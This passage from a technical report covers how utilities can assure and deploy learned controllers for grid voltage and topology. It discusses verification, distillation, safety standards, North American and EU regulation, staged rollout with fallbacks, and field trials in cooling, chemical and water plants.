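If the other hazards add 0.025, the total is 0.037, well below the claimed limit of 0.1. But if crews forget one time in ten, this hazard alone contributes 0.12 and the claim fails. In that case, adding a remote position indicator to the switch would improve safety more than training the policy for another month.

The evidence also has to measure how often a model misses dangers. *Artificial Intelligence* (Dziho, 2026), a presentation from Texas RE, the reliability body for Texas, describes a demonstration model that predicts which buses are at risk of poor voltage. The model was right for 38 of 45 buses, an accuracy of 84%, but it missed five of the 21 buses at risk. That 24% miss rate is the figure that matters in an assurance case. The model also used a single power flow with no outages, so the miss rate applies only to one moment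 on one grid.

### Proving what a network can output

Formal verification replaces a sample of test inputs with a proof about every input in a stated region. For a network $f$, the statement to prove is

$$f(x)\in Y\quad\text{for every }x\in X$$

where $X$ might be all combinations of voltages from 0.95 to 1.05 p.u. and $Y$ the acceptable outputs.

Most policy networks consist of weighted sums followed by a function that turns negative numbers into zero. A tiny example is

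$$y=\max(0,x)-\max(0,x-0.5),\qquad 0\le x\le1$$

The simplest method of proof calculates the range of each term separately. The first term lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.5, so $y$ must lie between −0.5 and 1. These bounds are correct but too loose, because the method does not account for both terms depending on the same $x$. Splitting the problem at $x=0.5$ gives the exact range. Below 0.5 the second term is zero and $y$ equals $x$, while above 0.5 $y$ is always 0.5, so $y$ lies between 0 and 0.5.

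An exact verifier does the same splitting for every neuron. It can describe a neuron $h=\max(0,z)$, with $z$ between a negative $l$ and a positive $u$, by the conditions

$$h\ge0,\quad h\ge z,\quad h\le u\,b,\quad h\le z-l(1-b),\quad b\in\{0,1\}$$

where $b$ records whether the neuron is on. An optimiser then searches for the input that gives the worst output. Each neuron can double the number of cases. A network with two layers of 256 neurons, a common size for a grid policy, has up to $2^{512}$ of them, or about $10^{154}$. Verifiers avoid most of these because many neurons stay on or off throughout a small input region, but the work still grows quickly with the size of the network and the region.

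In 2020, Andreas Venzke and colleagues applied this method to small neural networks, with roughly 150 neurons, that imitate an optimal power flow on standard test grids with up to 300 buses. The proven worst violations of grid limits were up to about ten times as large as the worst ones found by random sampling. They occurred at the edges of the input range used in training, and training on a wider range reduced them. Sampling missed the worst cases even on networks this small, which is a good argument for verification.

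The proof covers only the stated inputs and the grid model it uses. Venzke and colleagues used a linear power flow model, which leaves out voltage limits. A proof about one decision also does not cover a sequence of decisions, in which each action changes the next input.

The feeder controller doesn't need a proof that its targets stay between 0.986 and 1.014, because a line of code enforces that. Verification is more useful for properties that the filter cannot enforce so simply. For example, engineers could try to prove that a meter error of 0.002 p.u. never shifts the target by more than 0.005. If the verifier finds a counterexample, it gives them the exact readings that cause the larger shift.

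### Distilling a policy into rules

Another way to make a policy easier to review is to replace the network with a simpler model that an engineer can read. Policy distillation does this by training the simpler model to copy the trained network's decisions. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) distilled a PPO agent on the simulated 14-bus grid.

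They ran the agent and kept only the states in which some line was above 85% of its limit. For each one, they drew three actions from the agent's probabilities. They then fitted a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action, and limited it to 100 endings. They also fitted a random forest, which combines the votes of 100 larger trees and has 190,628 nodes in total, too many to read.

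| Controller | Agreement with the agent's top choice | Average steps survived, out of 6,048 | Three-week episodes completed, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | – | 1,584 | 3 |
| PPO agent | – | 3,884 | 37 |
| Decision tree | 78.3% | 4,728 | 59 |
| Random forest | 63.3% | 4,728 | 59 |

The tree and the forest, both trained to copy the agent, kept the grid running longer than the agent did. Dmitruka and Freivalds plausibly suggest that this is because the agent had not finished learning and still chose actions partly at random, while the tree always chooses the same action in the same state. Always taking the agent's most probable action might have produced the same improvement without a tree. The forest kept the grid running as long as the tree did, despite matching the agent's actions much less often, so agreement with the agent is a poor measure of how well a copy controls the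 grid.

The agent's behaviour was also simple to begin with. It had 219 possible actions, but in stressed states it mostly chose two, each of which rearranges one substation. One leaf of the tree covers 89.6% of the samples and always gives the same action. A rule that rearranges that substation whenever a line is heavily loaded might do nearly as well, but Dmitruka and Freivalds did not test one.

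Distillation can also lose important information. The agent relied mainly on line loadings, whereas the tree relies mainly on which busbar each element is connected to. If the grid has the same layout on a mild night and a hot afternoon, such a tree may not distinguish them well enough. In one episode, the tree's actions briefly loaded a line above 120% of its limit. The tree's tests also refer to the layout of one grid, so adding a line could make them meaningless.

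A readable rule can still be long. The longest path through the decision tree has 18 questions. But an engineer can check the tree's 100 endings one by one, and a program can prove statements about them far more easily than about a network with 512 neurons. If a utility installs the tree, it should run every test on the tree itself, because the original network is a different controller.

### Where functional-safety standards fit

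IEC 61508, the general international standard for functional safety, already gives engineers in many industries a method for approving equipment that prevents accidents. It assigns each safety function one of four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a function in constant use, SIL 1 allows between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-5}$ dangerous failures an hour, and each higher level is ten times stricter.

Suppose the engineers allow the fixed voltage band to fail once in 200 years. That is

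$$\frac{1}{200\times8{,}760}\approx5.7\times10^{-7}\text{ failures an hour}$$

which falls within SIL 2. A short program on a reliable substation controller can realistically meet that level. The learned policy would struggle to reach even SIL 1. The 30 failure-free simulated years calculated earlier support a rate below one failure in ten years, or $1.1\times10^{-5}$ an hour, which just misses it.

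Software does not wear out, so the standard relies mainly on disciplined development to prevent design errors. Engineers write down each requirement, trace it to a piece of code, and test that code. This works badly for a neural network because no particular weight corresponds to a requirement such as "lower the voltage when solar output is high". Code coverage, the share of a program that the tests have run, is also uninformative. A network performs nearly the same multiplications for every input, so a single test can run almost all of its code.

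ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, addresses this mismatch without setting requirements. It classifies AI by how much it affects a safety function and by how far existing safety methods can assess it. It therefore classifies a policy that directly decides when to trip a line very differently from one that saves energy within an independently enforced limit. A follow-up series, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn this approach into more detailed requirements.

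The practical approach for a utility is to apply IEC 61508 to the band, timer and fallback, and to make no safety claim for the policy. The policy must then be unable to change those components. If they share a server with the policy, a memory fault in the policy's software could disable the band, and the separation claimed in the assurance case would not hold.

### What to retest after a change

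An assurance case describes one version of a controller on one version of a grid. A change to either should reopen the arguments that depended on what changed.

| Change | What may no longer hold | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained policy | Energy savings, number of target changes, proofs about the network | Simulation on unused weeks, a replay of recorded data, and the proofs |
| New line or permanent layout | The voltage study, the band and the old target | The study first, then the filter, fallback and policy tests |
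| More solar or load, within the stated limits | The assumed voltage rise and drop | A seasonal comparison with smart meters |
| SCADA or EMS update | The order, scaling and timing of inputs | Recorded inputs, late-data tests and handover to the fallback |
| New band, timer or fallback setting | Every safety argument that uses it | All tests of that component, with an independent review |

Retraining the policy doesn't affect the voltage argument because the band stays the same. This is one of the main benefits of enforcing safety outside the policy. If the argument depended on the policy, each retraining would require the full set of failure-free simulated years again.

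Engineers still need to know how the new version behaves. They can run both versions on a year of recorded inputs, which covers 105,120 five-minute decisions. If the targets differ by more than 0.005 p.u. in 1% of cases, engineers have about 1,050 differences to examine. If most of these fall on hot afternoons, the new version needs more tests in hot weather.

Unreported changes are the hardest to control. *AI Change Management for Utilities*, a September 2026 article from the security consultancy Ampyx Cyber, points out that a supplier's model update can alter a tool's behaviour without changing the configuration record that NERC's cybersecurity rules require. That record covers items such as the operating system, installed software and open network ports, and a new weight file may leave all of them unchanged. Ampyx Cyber recommends first listing each AI tool, its data sources and its users,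 because a utility cannot assign an owner to a tool it does not know it has.

The signed policy files described earlier also block silent updates, as long as the policy runs on the utility's own equipment. The utility should keep the previous version ready to reinstall.

### What the law requires in North America

NERC's reliability standards become binding in the United States when FERC approves them, and penalties can exceed $1.5 million a day for each violation. The standards generally cover equipment at 100 kV and above, so they usually wouldn't apply to the feeder controller. The utility would approve the controller internally and answer to its state regulator for the voltage that customers receive.

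Several standards would apply to a learned controller for transmission voltage, although none includes a test for learned software. The transmission operator must maintain reliability in its area whatever tools it uses, and must staff its control room with NERC-certified operators. Planners must also represent automatic voltage devices in their studies.

NERC's definition of a remedial action scheme excludes controllers that remotely switch shunt reactors and capacitors to regulate voltage, a task operators would otherwise do by hand. A learned controller limited to that task would therefore not need the PRC-012 review, though a cautious utility could still ask its reliability coordinator to review it.

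The Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) cybersecurity standards apply to equipment whose loss or misuse could harm the transmission grid within 15 minutes, and classify it as high, medium or low impact. They would normally cover a policy that can switch reactors by itself. When FERC reviewed the latest rules for low-impact systems, it noted that most systems are in that group and are subject to fewer requirements.

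FERC's *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026) approved those rules in March 2026. That month, FERC's *Order No. 919; Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) also approved 11 modified CIP standards on running several virtual computers on shared hardware. These rules can help protect a policy from tampering, but a utility could comply with all of them and still install a policy whose training data contained no summer evenings.

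Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026) describes a proposed "100-series" of CIP standards, a parallel and more flexible set for cloud and other third-party systems. *CIP Roadmap* (Buchanan, 2026), a NERC presentation, reports that NERC has given its cloud project high priority and invited informal comments until 21 August. These proposals are not law, so a utility cannot use them today to justify running its policy on a supplier's cloud service.

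### What is still only advice

In 2024, NERC published a white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations. It treats the software as an aid to human operators and creates no new duties. According to Georgoulis in *CIP Roadmap*, NERC followed it in January 2026 with a wider review of security risks. The review considered AI, but the recommendations Buchanan lists do not include an AI standard.

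In the survey behind that review, attacks on AI tools ranked 18th out of 21 risks. This is weak evidence that learned control is safe, because the survey had 88 responses, the scores were close together, and 43 responses indicated fatigue with the number of risks. The survey also covered attacks on AI, so it did not measure the danger of a policy that makes a bad decision without an attacker.

The guidance from CISA and its partners, which NSA (2025) announced on 3 December 2025, is more specific about control. It is advice too, although a regulator or court could later ask why a utility ignored it. CISA recommends that utilities:

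- test first on dedicated equipment, then on realistic systems with hardware in the loop, and only then in production;
- set thresholds for returning to conventional automation or manual control;
- log the AI's inputs and outputs under an identity separate from any person or ordinary machine;
- send data out to the AI system without giving it lasting access to the control network;
- add the AI's failures, and ways to bypass it, to their emergency procedures.

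CISA also warns that existing AI standards mostly address office computing, and that AI may not meet the safety certification required for critical infrastructure. It says it is still unclear whether tools that explain a neural network's decisions are good enough for industrial control. An assurance case should therefore not depend on the software's explanations of its own decisions.

Stewart and colleagues expect AI adoption to outpace regulation and suggest matching controls to the consequences of failure. Under their approach, utilities can automate customer energy reports more fully, while high-consequence actions may need a conventional fallback and manual control. The feeder case applies the same idea within a single controller by setting the strictest requirements for the components that prevent harm.

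### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which is legally binding, lists AI systems intended as safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity among its high-risk uses. The duties for these systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as lifts, the date is 2 August 2028.

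It is less clear whether a voltage controller is a safety component. The Act's definition includes any component whose failure endangers people or property. But its introductory text on critical infrastructure describes safety components more narrowly, as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people but that the infrastructure can function without, such as a system that monitors water pressure.

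A learned overvoltage safeguard would probably count. There is a good argument that the feeder policy does not, because an independent band prevents the harm. A learned controller that regulates voltage with no independent limit is harder to classify, since the grid needs it to function and its failure could damage property. A utility should record its reasoning about the classification before it buys or builds the system.

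For a high-risk system, the provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, check the training data, keep technical documents and logs, and design for human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Providers of AI for critical infrastructure can assess their own compliance without an outside certification body. A utility that develops a controller and puts it into service under its own name is both its provider and its user. As the user, it must keep the system's logs for at least six months and assign competent people to oversee the system.

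If a high-risk system causes a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, the provider must report it within two days of learning of it. Breaches of these duties can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. For a large company, the higher of the two limits applies.

The Act also requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but a provider can describe certain changes in advance and include them in the original assessment. For example, a utility could specify monthly retraining with the same inputs, network size, band and acceptance tests. Adding a new type of command would fall outside that description.

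### Who answers for a wrong action

Suppose the planning department connects more solar to the feeder, bringing the total to 3.6 MW, but nobody tells the team responsible for the controller. The policy chooses 1.014, the tap changer and meter errors bring the substation to 1.02, and a customer's voltage reaches 1.056. The policy and the band both worked as designed, but the utility's process for enforcing the 3 MW condition failed, and the utility is responsible for that failure.

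NERC's standards likewise place duties on the registered organisation, which keeps them even if it buys the policy from a supplier. The operator on shift needs the authority to switch the policy off, but should not be blamed for a decision that took effect before anyone could review it. CISA states that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety, and advises utilities to define the roles of everyone involved. In the feeder case, one named person should track the amount of solar, another should approve new versions of the policy, and a third should be responsible for the band.

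In the United States, many utilities have regulator-approved terms that limit the compensation customers can claim for an outage unless the utility was grossly negligent. An assurance case can become important evidence in a dispute over such a claim, because it may show either that the utility took reasonable care or that it wrote down a serious doubt and did nothing about it.

European customers may have a more direct claim. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about an overvoltage that a distribution company counts as a producer of electricity if it changes the voltage before delivery. Producers can be liable for damage from a defective product even without negligence. A new EU product liability directive explicitly covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A customer with damaged appliances might therefore have a claim against the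 utility for defective electricity, and possibly another against the supplier of defective software.

The utility may also be able to recover losses from the supplier, but only if the contract allows it and the supplier is still in business. Stewart and colleagues warn that smaller utilities often lack the bargaining power to get products changed, and that suppliers may not stay in business as long as the equipment is in use. The contract should therefore require notice of every model update, a way to disable the AI features, and access to the files and records needed to keep the controller running or remove it safely.

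## Moving in stages from advice to control

Once a learned controller is approved, a utility can hand over control gradually. A cautious deployment has four stages. In the first, called shadow mode, the policy runs on live data but only logs its outputs. It then advises operators, next acts automatically within a narrow band, and finally acts within a wider one. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe a similar route for buildings, where a program starts by only monitoring the plant and later suggests setpoints.

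| Stage | What it tests | What to log | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Whether the policy gets usable data and makes sensible requests | Each request, next to what the old controller did | The engineers running the test |
| Advice | Whether real effects match the predicted ones | The operator's answer, the reason and the time taken | Any operator, by declining |
| Automatic, narrow band | Whether the controller works unattended and hands over safely | Commands, filter corrections and handovers | Any operator on shift, and automatic checks |
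| Automatic, wider band | Whether the benefit justifies the upkeep | The same, plus energy use and equipment wear | Any operator on shift, and automatic checks |

At every stage, the log should also contain the policy's version, its inputs, and the time at which each measurement arrived.

Shadow mode logs the policy's commands without carrying them out, so it cannot show what they would have led to. If the policy issues a command at 18:00 to lower the voltage, the voltage stays where it was, and the policy issues the same command at 18:05. After an hour the log has 12 identical commands, although a single tap change might have been enough. Engineers therefore also need to run a simulator that starts each day from the measured state and applies the policy's commands.

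Switching to the fallback controller is a separate decision from moving the policy back a stage. The fallback controller takes over within minutes and may be needed only until a data link recovers. Moving back a stage reduces the policy's authority until engineers have found out what went wrong.

### A plan for one feeder

The feeder controller in the previous section may choose substation voltage targets from 0.986 to 1.014 p.u. and change them 12 times a day. Its fallback is a fixed target of 1.000 p.u. The thresholds below are illustrative, and a utility would have to set its own from its feeder's records.

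| Stage | Entry test | Minimum duration | Signs that should send it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | The policy has passed its simulation tests, and its data link is read-only | 12 weeks, with ten cold evenings and ten sunny middays | More than 5% of a week's requests fall outside 0.986–1.014 |
| Advice | Usable output in 99.5% of steps, and under 1% of requests outside the band | 8 weeks | Operators reject over 20% of suggestions, or over 5% of accepted changes miss the predicted customer voltage by more than 0.005 p.u. |
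| Automatic, 0.994–1.006, six changes a day | At least 95% of accepted changes within 0.005 p.u. of prediction, and ten successful handover drills out of ten | 26 weeks, with a winter and a summer peak | The limits cut over 2% of a week's requests, or the fallback takes over unexpectedly three times in a month |
| Automatic, 0.986–1.014, 12 changes a day | No customer voltage outside 0.95–1.05 because of the controller | 12 months, then a yearly review | The same signs, or no measurable benefit after a year |

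If the controller pushes a customer's voltage outside the limits, the old target should take over at once and the policy should return to shadow mode. A retrained policy should also start in shadow mode, though two weeks may be enough if the band has not changed. The safety argument holds only up to 3 MW of solar capacity, so engineers might repeat the feeder study when capacity reaches 2.8 MW.

Thresholds that are too sensitive would make the plan unworkable. If a plan has five return signs, and a sound controller has a 2% chance of triggering each one in any week, it has only a 7% chance of completing 26 weeks without triggering any. If the weekly chance for each sign is 0.1%, that rises to 88%. Engineers can use the shadow-mode log to estimate how often each sign would appear by accident.

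The trial is also far too short to confirm the claim of fewer than one violation in ten years. Even if no violations occur in the 26 weeks, the most that can be concluded with 95% confidence is that they happen less than about once every two months. But the trial can reveal mistakes in the feeder study, such as assuming a customer's voltage is higher than it is.

Measuring the energy saving takes longer than one might expect. Assume that lowering the voltage by 1% saves 0.8% of energy, and that daily use varies by 3% after adjusting for the weather. In the narrow band, the policy can lower the voltage by at most 0.6%, which saves about 0.5%. If the policy and the old target alternate daily for 26 weeks, each gets 91 days, and the typical error in the comparison is

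$$3\%\times\sqrt{\frac{2}{91}}\approx0.44\%$$

The narrow-band stage can therefore test safety but can hardly show whether the policy saves anything. The wider band allows savings of up to about 1.1%, which a year of alternating days would be enough to detect.

Every target in the wider band is safe, so the utility could take the simpler option of fixing the target at 0.986 and get most of the saving without a policy. The last stage should rotate among the policy, the old target and a fixed target of 0.986. The policy can save more than the fixed 0.986 target only if lower voltage sometimes wastes energy, for example because motors draw more current and heat the lines. If a year of rotation shows no clear difference between the two, the utility should keep the target fixed at 0.986.

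### Learned advice in Jiangsu

The best-known attempt to bring reinforcement learning into a transmission control room is in Jiangsu, eastern China. *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation*, by Diao, Shi and colleagues, describes a prototype installed in the provincial grid company's control centre. It exchanges data with the EMS every five minutes and produces an action in under 20 milliseconds. The policy is meant to keep voltages in range and reduce losses without overloading lines. It is trained with soft actor-critic, one of the algorithms that RL2Grid tested, mostly offline with periodic online updates.

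Diao and colleagues report that the trained agents did this effectively on actual snapshots of the grid. But these numerical studies show only that the actions worked in a model that started from real conditions. They do not establish that the software sent commands to equipment by itself. There seems to be no public account of whether the prototype stayed in use.

Earlier slides from the research institute GEIRI North America suggest that its developers planned to start with advice. *Grid Mind* (Shi and Wang, 2019) presents a design in which the agent suggests an action and gives its expected result, and a supervisor verifies the action before anyone carries it out. Shi and Wang saw the program as an operator's assistant in the medium term and the core of automatic grid operation in the long term.

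### Topology tools without learning

TenneT, the Dutch transmission operator, has an advice tool in operational use that does not rely on learning. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, in *GridOptions Tool*, describe how it helps operators plan the next day's topology in a part of the 110 kV grid with nine controllable substations. It works in four steps:

1. Calculate flows for every permitted topology and time step with a fast linear model, including the loss of single elements.
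2. Keep topologies that stay within limits for long periods, so that operators rarely have to switch.
3. Search for the best sequences of topologies under many different weightings of line loading and switching effort.
4. Select 20 to 30 varied plans and check them with the full power flow software that operators already use.

Viebahn and colleagues report an early finding that relatively simple plans often cut the loading of congested lines by 10–20%. The plans also compared well with the ones operators usually considered. A detailed analysis of many congested days is still to come.

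The full search was too slow, and new plans every day risked overloading the operators, who have to understand a plan before they can use it. TenneT's first deployment therefore used a fixed shortlist of plans. The software checks them against each day's forecast, and engineers revise the list with the operators about once a month. A learned adviser that proposed a new plan every five minutes would be much more likely to overload the operators.

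Other grid operators are at a similar point. *Network Topology Optimisation*, an October 2025 survey by Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO), found 13 transmission operators using partly developed tools. The tools mostly support same-day or next-day planning, and staff usually run the simulations by hand and then advise the control room. None of the tools is fully integrated with the operator's EMS and SCADA systems. Only a few operators had begun to use machine learning, so the survey does not show that learned policies are running grids.

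The savings also come largely from conventional methods. NESO cites a North American tool that saved $100 million in congestion costs. For Britain, it estimates that considering two or three topology actions together could save another 1–3% of balancing costs, possibly £75 million a year. Balancing costs were £2.5 billion in 2023/24, so that figure is the top of the range, and the bottom is about £25 million.

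### Closed-loop control in other plants

No public account, from China or elsewhere, seems to describe a learned policy that controls a transmission grid without an operator's approval. The best evidence about closed-loop control comes from cooling systems and a chemical plant.

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports tests of a learned controller on a university's chiller plant and on a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. This work built on earlier work at Google's data centres, described in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018). At ENEOS Materials' chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, a controller from the automation company Yokogawa adjusts two valves on a distillation column, according to *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in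 control of a chemical plant*, a Control Global article that Yokogawa sponsored.

| Plant | Time under AI control | Reported saving | Limits | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two commercial cooling systems | Alternate days for three months at each | 9% and 13% of energy, compared with tuned rules | 59 on actions and 24 on predicted readings | The rule-based controller |
| Google data centres | Nine months of results | 12% at launch, rising to about 30%, compared with past efficiency | Operators' limits, checked in the cloud and again on site | On-site rules |
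| ENEOS distillation column | 35 days at first, and now more than four years | About 40% of steam, compared with manual control | Rule-based limits and existing interlocks | The plant's conventional control system |

The commercial cooling tests have the strongest design because the two controllers alternated daily. Luo and colleagues discarded the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. Engineers had also tuned the old rules beforehand. The main limit is that the tests ran between warmer and cooler seasons. The controller saved more in cool weather and at low load, so the saving over a whole year could differ. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats the tests as two field experiments rather than a lasting rollout.

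The survey does not count Google's system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because a program that predicts energy use and picks the best action is not necessarily a reinforcement learning controller. Luo and colleagues, several of whom worked for Google or DeepMind, say the core of their own learning algorithm is similar to Google's. The 30% figure is weaker evidence because it comes from comparing the system with an earlier period instead of alternating days.

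### How the cooling controller made decisions

Every five minutes, the cooling controller generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that met the limits on actions. Ten neural networks then predicted the energy use and sensor readings that each combination would produce over the next 15 minutes. The controller discarded a combination unless

$$\mu+\sigma\le u$$

where $\mu$ is the average predicted reading, $\sigma$ is the spread among the networks and $u$ is the limit. With a water temperature limit of 45°F and a prediction of 44.6°F, a spread of 0.3 passes and a spread of 0.5 fails. From the remaining combinations, the controller usually chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use, with a penalty for uncertainty. In 5% of decisions, or about 14 a day, it tried a promising but less certain combination in order to learn.

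Such experiments are tolerable in a building, where a mistake reduces comfort or wastes some energy. They could be acceptable on a feeder if they stay inside a fixed safe band, but they would be hard to justify on a transmission grid.

Luo and colleagues had no accurate simulator, and the old controller's records were a poor substitute. That controller rarely varied its settings, so the networks learned to predict energy use without relying on the actions. The researchers eventually trained only on data from the new controller's operation, although they had about ten times as much from the old one. A shadow-mode log has the same weakness as the old controller's records, because it contains only the old controller's actions.

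The trial also revealed mistakes in the limits. Some conflicted, which at times left the new controller with no permitted action. Others were so tight that the old controller broke them too. The researchers found several of these mistakes by looking for actions that the old controller took but the new one could not. A utility can run the same check in shadow mode.

A chiller's sensor read 2°F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe, and the controller correctly learned that a chiller setpoint of 47°F would produce 45°F water in the pipe. If a technician corrected the chiller's sensor, the same setpoint would produce water 2°F above the limit until the controller adapted. A learned controller should therefore also return to advice for a few days after technicians recalibrate an important sensor.

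The handover rules would suit a substation well. The old controller ran the plant by default, and an operator had to flip a switch to let the new one take over. The old controller took back control automatically if the new one broke a limit by more than a set tolerance or could not find a permitted action. Staff could also end the test at any time, and someone had to flip the switch again before it could resume.

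### The chemical plant's route to automatic control

ENEOS followed nearly the same stages as the feeder plan. Before the trial, operators adjusted the two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady and use as much waste heat as possible. Conventional automation had not managed this. Engineers trained the policy in a simulator of the plant, then checked it against past data, including how it would have acted when problems occurred. If they could not explain its behaviour or see a clear energy benefit, they retrained it.

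For the next six months, operators reviewed the policy's suggestions and typed the ones they accepted into the control system. At one every 15 minutes, the policy could have made about 17,500 suggestions in that time. It then ran the valves by itself from 17 January to 21 February 2022. An ENEOS manager told Control Global that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". Yokogawa (2022) reports that the plant's existing interlocks stayed active and that staff had planned how to respond if the AI system malfunctioned.

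Control Global reports that nobody had to take over manually in those 35 days, but that may be partly because operators were unsure of their authority. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls several phone calls from operators asking whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. A utility should state in writing that the operator on shift can switch the policy off without asking anyone, and should count the times operators wanted to.

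The longer record is more useful. Yokogawa (2023) reports stable control for almost a year while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C, and says the same model could stay in use after changes to the plant during a maintenance shutdown. But the company later reported that a new version started in April 2022, after a scheduled shutdown, so the record of more than four years probably covers at least two versions. Even if it covered only one, four years without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, only that failures occur less often than about once every 16 months.

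### Trials at water utilities

In Drayton Valley, Alberta, researchers built a small water treatment plant inside the existing one to test reinforcement learning, according to the University of Alberta's *AI pilot project aims to make water treatment greener, more efficient* (2020). The program tried different chemicals, doses and times for cleaning the membranes. A bad decision could not affect the town's supply because all of the treated water went to the sewage system, according to *ISL Adapt* by Amii, an Alberta research institute that took part.

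A pilot plant in Orange County, California, also reproduces a full-scale water recycling plant in miniature. ORNL's *digital twin innovation cuts energy costs water purification* describes how a digital twin, a simulation that exchanges data with the real equipment, prompts the pilot to change its flow. A digital twin can do this without reinforcement learning, so the project mainly supports testing on a small copy first.

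In June 2026, RLCore launched a commercial controller for water and wastewater plants that keeps learning while it runs. Operators set its limits, increase its authority in steps and can override it at any time. WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization* describes a "warm-up phase" on the plant's historical data, and names chemical dosing, pumping and aeration as the best targets because they cost the most. These are mostly the company's own claims, and utilities need measured results from named plants before relying on them.

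Continuous learning also complicates approval, because a policy that changes every day would need testing every day unless fixed limits prevent all serious harm. Most plants are still more cautious. Wastewater Digest's *Operators are building trust in machine learning recommendations at wastewater plants* reports that US facilities are installing machine learning to inform operators rather than automate their work.

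### What transfers to a power grid

Alternating days, a manual switch for resuming AI control and a long period in which the AI only gives advice would all work on a feeder. However, the 40% steam saving can't be used to estimate how much a voltage controller could save.

The timing also suits slow voltage control, because the cooling controller and the distillation column both allow minutes between decisions, as a substation voltage target does. None of these trials tested a controller during an event as fast as the Iberian blackout.

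Grids also lack a safe way to stop. Interlocks can shut down a distillation column, and the Drayton Valley researchers could send their water to the sewer, but shutting down a transmission grid is the accident its controls are meant to prevent. The nearest equivalent to a pilot plant is a laboratory grid or a microgrid that can disconnect from the main grid. A feeder with an independent voltage band comes close, because it can return to its old voltage target without interrupting supply.

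### How much advice an operator can judge

A policy that gives advice every five minutes makes 144 suggestions in a 12-hour shift. An operator who spent two minutes judging each one would need almost five hours. The feeder controller should issue a suggestion only when its recommended target has differed from the present target by at least one tap step for 15 minutes. If this reduced the number to six a shift, judging them would take 12 minutes.

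Whether advice adds work depends on what it replaces. At ENEOS, operators were already adjusting the valves by hand, so following suggestions replaced that task. A feeder with a fixed target needs almost no attention today, so any advice is extra work. Google's first system only gave recommendations, and Gamble and Gao report that operators asked about automatic control because carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision.

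A long advice stage can weaken operators' review of the policy's suggestions, because they may get into the habit of accepting them. Suppose a policy makes 12 suggestions a day and 2% are wrong, or about 88 a year. Operators who catch 90% of the errors let about nine through. If habit lowers that to 50%, they let 44 through, but the acceptance rate rises only from 98.2% to 99%. A high acceptance rate may therefore reflect either a good policy or operators who have stopped checking.

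Engineers can distinguish the two by planting wrong suggestions in a training simulator, where accepting one does no harm. Even if operators reject all 20 planted errors, their true miss rate could still be as high as 14%. They may also be more alert in a simulator than on a night shift, so engineers should also measure how long live decisions take. If the typical time falls from two minutes to five seconds, operators have probably stopped checking.

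ERCOT notes that experts may hesitate to trust recommendations from models whose reasoning they cannot follow. Explanations may help, but operators need to be able to use them quickly. For a suggested voltage change, the predicted lowest and highest customer voltages with and without the change would probably be more useful than a chart of the model's most influential inputs. NESO found that operators were not apprehensive about AI tools that helped with their work, but that the tools' interfaces were underdeveloped.

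### Alarms and lost practice

Automatic control reduces the number of decisions operators make but can add alarms. If a utility has 200 controllers that each make a request every five minutes, and safety filters correct 1% of those requests, an alarm for each correction would sound every two and a half minutes on average. Routine corrections should go to the log, and operators should hear only about those that need action, such as when a controller has switched to its fallback. Viebahn and colleagues warn that adding a separate screen for each tool can overload operators and make it harder for them to follow the state of the grid.

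Operators lose practice at manual control more slowly, and the loss is harder to notice. After four years of automatic control at ENEOS, a recently hired operator may never have run those valves by hand through a winter. If the policy then fails on a cold night, the safety of returning to manual control depends on that operator's skill.

The feeder is less exposed to a loss of operator skill because its fallback is a fixed target, which needs no skill to operate. A topology adviser's fallback is an operator who can find a remedy unaided. A utility could switch the adviser off for one shift a month and have each operator solve several congestion cases in a simulator every quarter. If operators become slower or miss remedies they used to find, the adviser should show its suggestion only after they have proposed their own.

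### How much automation grid operators want

PJM, which runs the transmission grid in all or part of 13 US states and Washington, D.C., has publicly ruled out autonomous operation. "We're not talking about autonomous operation of the grid," its chief strategy officer wrote on 19 October in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO* (Khan, 2026). Khan added that the operator's discretion matters more than ever. Khan supports uses such as planning outages, improving forecasts, checking whether power plants follow instructions and training operators. The column is not a formal rule, so it does not settle what PJM might allow for a narrow function with an independent safeguard.

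ERCOT also favours decision support. It currently uses machine learning to forecast battery charge and the demand from large flexible loads, and to detect unusual market prices. But it expects AI-driven automation to reduce manual errors and improve real-time control, so it is more open to automatic action than PJM is in its column.

NESO expects humans to stay in the loop, although it wants software to do much more of the work. It plans to have a first topology tool for the whole British grid by March 2028, with a support team to help the control room use it. By 2036, it plans to integrate the tool with SCADA and the EMS and add checks of voltage and stability. NESO estimates that full automation would need £50–100 million of investment. Larson (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the US government's Genesis Mission also funds AI for managing grid operations and supporting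 operators in real time.

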